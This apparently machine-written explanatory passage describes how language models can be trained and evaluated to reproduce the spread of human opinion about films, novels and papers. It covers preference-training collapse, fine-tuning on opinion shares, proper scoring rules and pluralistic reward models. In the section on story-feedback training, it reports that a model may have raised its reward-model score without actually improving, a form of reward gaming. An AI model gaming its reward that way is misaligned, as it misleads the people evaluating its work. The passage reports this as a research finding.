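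Simple baselines help testers interpret the assistant's score. One predicts equal shares of viewers at each rating for every film. A baseline that is harder to beat predicts the average shares from earlier films, which requires knowing how people generally rate films but nothing about the film in question. The human baseline should be people who guess the shares from the same material the assistant sees. For verdicts, the tester should instead hold out one real viewer and compare that viewer and the assistant with the same group. The tester can also compare two random halves of the real viewers to see how much of the remaining distance is due to chance.

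An accurate prediction is of little use if the assistant's ordinary answers give a different impression. Some test questions should therefore be worded as a user would ask them, such as "Is it any good?", without requesting percentages. People who haven't seen the film could read the reply and estimate how viewers rated it, much as Koehler's participants did after reading excerpts from reviews. The Wasserstein distance between their estimates and the real ratings would measure how well the reply informed them.

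## How a model can be trained to match human opinion

A developer who can measure the gap between a model's answers and people's opinions can train the model to reduce it. But the usual training on people's preferences often widens the gap, because it makes the model's answers less varied than people's opinions.

### Why preference training narrows answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters prefer a conventional answer to an equally good unusual one, training will favour conventional answers. Leaving out random noise, the proposal is that raters reward an answer *y* to a request *x* as follows:

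*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*)

Here *r*_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the model would have written it before preference training, and α is the weight raters give to typical text.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model was used to measure typicality. Zero would mean no bias. But typical answers may also be clearer than equally correct, less typical ones, which would give raters a sound reason to prefer them.

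Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. Equally useful answers then have probabilities proportional to π_ref^γ, where π_ref is the original model's probability for each answer and γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose the original model praises a film 60 per cent of the time and criticises it 40 per cent of the time, and both reviews are equally useful. If γ is 5, the trained model praises the film 0.6⁵/(0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 88 per cent of the time.

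The range of answers can narrow even if raters don't care about typicality. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that a single reward merges conflicting opinions, and that training then amplifies the majority's. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the favourable review, a standard reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a favourable review by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that wrote favourable reviews half the time before training would then write them 98 per cent of the time.

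Other stages of training besides preference training also narrow answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random in given proportions, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. For one open model, OLMo-2, the average total variation distance from the requested proportions was 0.24 after it had learned to predict text. It rose to 0.32 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. For a Mistral model, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 although its developer describes no reinforcement learning from human preferences, so raters' liking for typical text can't be the whole explanation.

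Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. In Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, the model writes a random string and uses it to choose an answer. With some reasoning models, the results came close to real random sampling.

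An assistant can report the spread of opinion without sampling individual answers. Jang and colleagues found that, on 100 survey questions, GPT-4o's average distance from people's answers was 0.46 when it simulated individual respondents and 0.22 when it directly described the share of people giving each answer. Training is more useful for correcting a model's estimates of opinion. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), simulated survey respondents were much too likely to say they enjoyed many kinds of music. One OpenAI model overstated the share of people who liked folk music by 63.6 percentage points, an error that more varied answers alone wouldn't correct.

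### Fine-tuning on shares of opinion

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. To teach a model the spread of opinion, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Collect many questions, along with the share of people who gave each answer. For films, these could be the shares of viewers who gave each star rating.
2. Show the model a question and read the probability it gives to each answer.
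3. Calculate a loss, a number that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the human shares.
4. Adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat with other questions.
5. Stop when the loss on a separate set of questions no longer falls, and test the model on a third set.

The usual loss is called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σₓ Σᵧ *P*(*y* | *x*) log *Q*(*y* | *x*)

*P* is the share of people who gave answer *y* to question *x*, and *Q* is the model's probability for that answer. For a single question, the loss is the sum of two parts. The first measures how much people disagree, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human shares exactly.

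Cross-entropy is the average log score from the previous section. For the film with two peaks, the favourable prediction had a loss of 1.87. Viewers' disagreement accounts for 1.47 of this, and the remaining divergence of about 0.39 is the error that training can remove. A developer can also train on single ratings without knowing the shares, because the average loss over many individual viewers has the same minimum.

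### Whether the training carries over to new questions

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tested this method on a small Llama model with one billion parameters. The main data were 1,506 American survey questions about subjects such as politics and religion. The model trained on 70 per cent of them. Another 15 per cent were used to decide when to stop training, and 15 per cent for the final test.

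The study compared fine-tuning with changes in temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even. These are the average Wasserstein distances from people's answers:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for every question | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen using the real answers | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, questions used in training | 0.12 |
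| Fine-tuned model, new questions | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned model did almost as well on new questions as on those it was trained on, so it hadn't merely memorised the answers. However, adjusting a single temperature setting achieved roughly half of the improvement. Fine-tuning may therefore have partly taught the model to predict more disagreement in general, which is little help in predicting who holds which opinion on a particular question.

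The study trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others to see whether learning carried over. Training on one topic improved the match on another in almost every combination. The largest gains were from Covid-19 and politics to trust in institutions, and from technology to the culture surrounding it. These topics overlap, since people's politics often shape how much they trust institutions. By analogy, training on opinions of thrillers might improve a model's match more for crime dramas than for poems. The study suggests applying the method to Goodreads reviews but did not test this.

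The model had more difficulty matching the second set of data, which consisted of open-ended answers from *Family Feud*, a television game show in which 100 people answer questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Its average total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, on new questions. On questions used in training it fell by 0.14, to 0.60, which suggests some memorisation. People's reasons for liking a novel are also open-ended, so a model may learn their ratings more easily than their reasons.

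### How many examples it takes

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers match. For the film whose ratings have two peaks, two viewers chosen at random give the same rating 25.5 per cent of the time. A model that always answered "three stars" would match itself every time, 3.9 times as often as two viewers do.

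Before training on survey answers, three of four small models repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, the typical repetition rate for all four models was within 10 per cent of the human rate on three large surveys. Training on fewer examples could increase repetition. The model that began closest to the human rate reached 2.2 times that rate on one survey before it recovered.

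Models' output isn't always less varied than people's, either. When the same models wrote computer programs, two of them initially produced more varied solutions than people did, and training reduced the difference.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that a model close to the human shares must have nearly the right amount of variety. If *C* is the chance that two answers match,

|*C*(*P*) − *C*(*Q*)| ≤ √KL(*P* ‖ *Q*)

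For example, if the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. But a small difference between the chances doesn't guarantee a small divergence, since a model that reversed the film's ratings, as in the earlier example, would still have the right amount of variety. A developer should therefore use this measure of variety alongside a distance between the shares.

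### Rewards for accurate shares

Fine-tuning on answer probabilities teaches a model to give each answer in the right proportion. An assistant that reports the spread has to state those proportions, and learning to match them may not make a model better at stating them. Reinforcement learning can directly train a model to state them. The model writes several replies to the same request, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

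The choice of score is important. Suppose a program rewards the model by multiplying the predicted share for each rating by the real share and adding up the results, Σ *qₖpₖ*. This seems reasonable, but it favours certainty. A reward based on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, avoids the problem. When a viewer gives *r* stars, the reward is 2*qᵣ* − Σ *qₖ*². Here are the average rewards for the film with two peaks:

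| Prediction | Σ *qₖpₖ* | Reward based on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact shares | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always five stars | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Always three stars | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The first reward would train a model to predict that everyone gives five stars, because that is the most common rating. The second is highest when the model reports the share of each rating accurately. The ranked probability score would also work.

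### Several rewards instead of one

Halpern and colleagues keep disagreement by replacing the single reward model with a group of them. They call the group pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. The error is the average of

(*p̂* − *p*)²

where *p̂* is the share of reward models that prefer the first answer and *p* is the share of people. If 70 per cent of people prefer one review to another, a single reward model that sides with them has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. With three equally weighted models, two of which prefer that review, the error is only about 0.001.

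The researchers proved that the number of reward models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of raters. A developer can also remove models that reflect extreme tastes with a limited loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated group can be computationally infeasible, so the researchers add models one at a time and train each to correct the remaining error. In their experiments, the resulting groups had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward.

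A developer would then train a separate version of the assistant with each reward. The assistant could present every version's answer, choose the version closest to a user's taste, or pick one at random. As with sampling opinions, picking at random would mislead someone who wanted to know what people think of a film.

The method can't recover which opinions go together. If half of readers prefer novel A to novel B, and half prefer novel C to novel D, these figures don't show whether the people who prefer A also prefer C. Many populations fit the same comparisons, so an assistant shouldn't treat each reward model as a real group of readers.

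### Training a model to cover several views

Sorensen and colleagues suggested training a model to combine a batch of different answers into one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* takes a related approach, rewarding a model for covering many perspectives in a single reply. The main parts of the reward are:

- **Coverage**, the share of a list of reference perspectives that the reply includes. A program matches each perspective in the reply with at most one on the list, so repeating a popular view earns nothing extra.
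- **Uniqueness**, the share of the reply's perspectives that differ from one another.

A smaller reward encourages the correct format. For a small Qwen model, training raised the average score on an automatic test of coverage from 16.6 to 46.7 out of 100. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised it only to 27.2. The test used questions about social situations, and AI wrote the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model would find the reasons real audiences give for liking or disliking a film.

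The reward also has no direct penalty for inventing views. If critics have five objections to a film, a reply that lists all five plus five invented ones gets full marks for coverage and uniqueness. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring validity, the share of views in the reply that people hold, which would be 50 per cent here. Even a fully valid list could create false balance, because the reward doesn't require the model to say how many people hold each view.

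### Models trained on paper reviews

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, trained a model to advise on research papers and predict their ratings. GUIDE-7B, a version of a Qwen model, first learned from 4,000 evaluations by DeepSeek-R1. It then wrote 16 pieces of advice for each of 1,000 ICLR papers. A separate program predicted a rating from each piece, and the researchers chose the best of the 16 by comparing the advice and predicted ratings with the human reviews. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen advice and repeated the process.

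These are the ratings for 1,000 later papers:

| Evaluator | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.46 |
| GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.40 | 0.10 |

GUIDE-7B's ratings were the least inflated of the AI evaluators', but they still averaged 0.68 points above the reviewers' and varied far less. One likely reason is that the reward for predicted ratings, the sum Σ *qₖpₖ* described above, encourages predictions concentrated on one rating. The researchers chose it partly for this effect. A model trained this way may learn to give lower ratings without learning how much reviewers disagree.

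GUIDE-7B also became somewhat better at identifying strong papers. In a test with a different database of related research, the conference had accepted 52 per cent of the papers GUIDE-7B ranked in the top 30 per cent, 43 per cent of those the untrained Qwen model ranked there, and about 32 per cent of all the papers in the test.

OpenReviewer, also trained on real reviews, did better on the distribution of scores in Żurawicki and colleagues' comparison. This may be because a model that learns from many individual reviews also learns how they differ, whereas GUIDE-7B learned first from DeepSeek-R1's evaluations and then from the pieces of its own advice that earned higher rewards. This explanation is uncertain because the two systems were tested differently.

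### Training better feedback on stories

An author may want useful criticism more than a predicted rating. *Help Me Write a Story* found that models' feedback often missed a story's main fault. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* trained three reward models on 1,920 pieces of feedback from that study and people's ratings of them. These models predict whether feedback addresses the story's biggest problem, is specific to the story, and would improve the story if followed.

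A language model then wrote eight pieces of feedback for each story. The reward for each was the average of the three scores, and training favoured feedback that scored above the average for its group. The method doesn't require examples of ideal feedback or revised stories.

Five people with experience of writing or editing each rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5:

| Model | Biggest problem | Specific | Would improve the story | Constructive overall |
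|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2, reward for improvement only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training made the feedback more constructive, and the reward for improvement alone worked better than all three together. But the reward models' scores overstated some of the progress. On one set of stories, the automatic score for addressing the biggest problem rose from 0.67 to 0.93 out of 1 with all three rewards. Human ratings on that question, which covered three sets of stories, hardly changed. The reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's ratings to begin with, so the language model may have learned to raise its score without getting better at finding the main fault.

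The experiment measured what people thought of the feedback. It didn't test whether the feedback predicts what readers think of the story, and no one revised the stories to see if they improved. An assistant trained this way could learn to give helpful suggestions and still be too optimistic about a manuscript's chances.

### Looking up reviews and rescaling scores

Training is expensive, and a developer has to repeat it as opinions change. When a work already has many ratings, an assistant can look them up instead, so its figures are current and it can cite their source. The figures still reflect any distortion in the ratings, such as the overrepresentation of people with strong feelings.

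Looking up similar works can help a model evaluate one that has no reviews. GUIDE-7B retrieves summaries of the ten most similar earlier papers before it gives advice. In a test with DeepSeek-R1, summaries worked better than full papers because more of them fitted into the space available. The conference had accepted 50 per cent of the model's top choices when the model used summaries and 47 per cent when it used full papers. For an unpublished novel, an assistant could look up how readers responded to comparable books.

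Rescaling is cheaper still. A developer can subtract a model's average bias from every score, or use a temperature τ to adjust its predicted shares:

new share for *k* stars = *qₖ*^(1/τ) / Σ*ⱼ* *qⱼ*^(1/τ)

A temperature above 1 makes the shares more even, but it can't change their order. If a model predicts that 90 per cent of viewers will give three stars to the film with two peaks, and divides the rest equally among the other ratings, no temperature will produce peaks at one and five stars. The closest possible result is an equal share for every rating.

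Rescaling can also make scores look more human while making them less accurate. GUIDE-7B's ratings would have the same mean and variance as the reviewers' if a developer changed each one to

5.13 + 2.58 × (old rating − 5.81)

Suppose the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the reviewers' ratings. The stretched scores would then have a typical error of about 1.32 points, which is worse than the 1.21 points from giving every paper a 5.13. Subtracting only the average bias of 0.68 points, without stretching the scores, would reduce the error to about 1.11. If a model can't judge papers precisely, its best predictions should vary less than human ratings. A developer therefore has to choose between scores that vary as much as human ratings and scores that predict those ratings more accurately.

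The three routes suit different works:

| Work | Looking up reviews | Rescaling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Gives the actual record of opinion | Unnecessary if the ratings are available | Adds little, and may repeat old ratings |
| New | Gives the first few opinions | Corrects a general bias in predictions | Can predict how later audiences will divide |
| Unpublished | Finds only similar works | Corrects a general bias in predictions | Can learn which features tend to divide readers |

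For a new work, an assistant can combine the first and third routes. Suppose a novel has four reviews, three of them favourable, and a trained model predicts that 60 per cent of readers will like it. If past results show that the model's prediction is about as informative as ten reviews, the combined estimate is (3 + 0.6 × 10)/(4 + 10), or 64 per cent. The prediction counts for less as more reviews arrive.

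### Which weaknesses researchers have tested

A trained model may match the share of people who hold each opinion without learning their reasons. The experiments on survey shares didn't test for reasons, and the experiment on Overton pluralism rewarded a range of perspectives without checking how common each one was. A developer could combine the two rewards, then ask readers who liked or disliked a novel whether the model had described their reasons correctly.

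Researchers have tested for memorisation, but not with famous novels or films. The small gap between old and new survey questions is encouraging, but the gap is larger on *Family Feud*, which is a concern. GUIDE-7B was tested on papers from a later conference than those in its training data, which is a sensible precaution. A developer could similarly test a model on films released after those in its training data.

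Training can't recover opinions that nobody collected or make an unrepresentative group representative, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. In the earlier example of a product with 1,000 buyers, a model that learned perfectly from the posted ratings would predict that 54 per cent of buyers give five stars, when the true share is 20 per cent. A test with a random sample of buyers could detect an error like this, but the studies of survey questions and papers couldn't, because they measured success against the same kind of data they used for training.

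The story-feedback study acknowledges a similar risk. Its reward models learned from the consensus of particular raters, so they may discourage unusual styles or unfamiliar ways of telling a story. The study didn't test whether this happened.

Some evidence suggests that training on disagreement can make a model worse at giving firm answers, though it doesn't always. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tested the small Llama model on multiple-choice questions that each had one correct answer. After training on survey shares, the model became less confident and less accurate on almost all of the 15 topics shown. The version trained on *Family Feud* became more confident and more accurate, but it got worse at creative writing. It cut off about a third of its stories early and often told jokes without a punchline.

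These results come from a single small model, and none of the questions involved evaluating a work. The danger of a model repeating reviewers' mistakes is clearest for scientific papers. If 30 per cent of reviewers miss an error in a proof, a model trained to match their opinions can be expected to call the proof correct 30 per cent of the time. A developer could reduce this risk by training the model to match opinion shares only on questions about what people think, and training it separately to check proofs.
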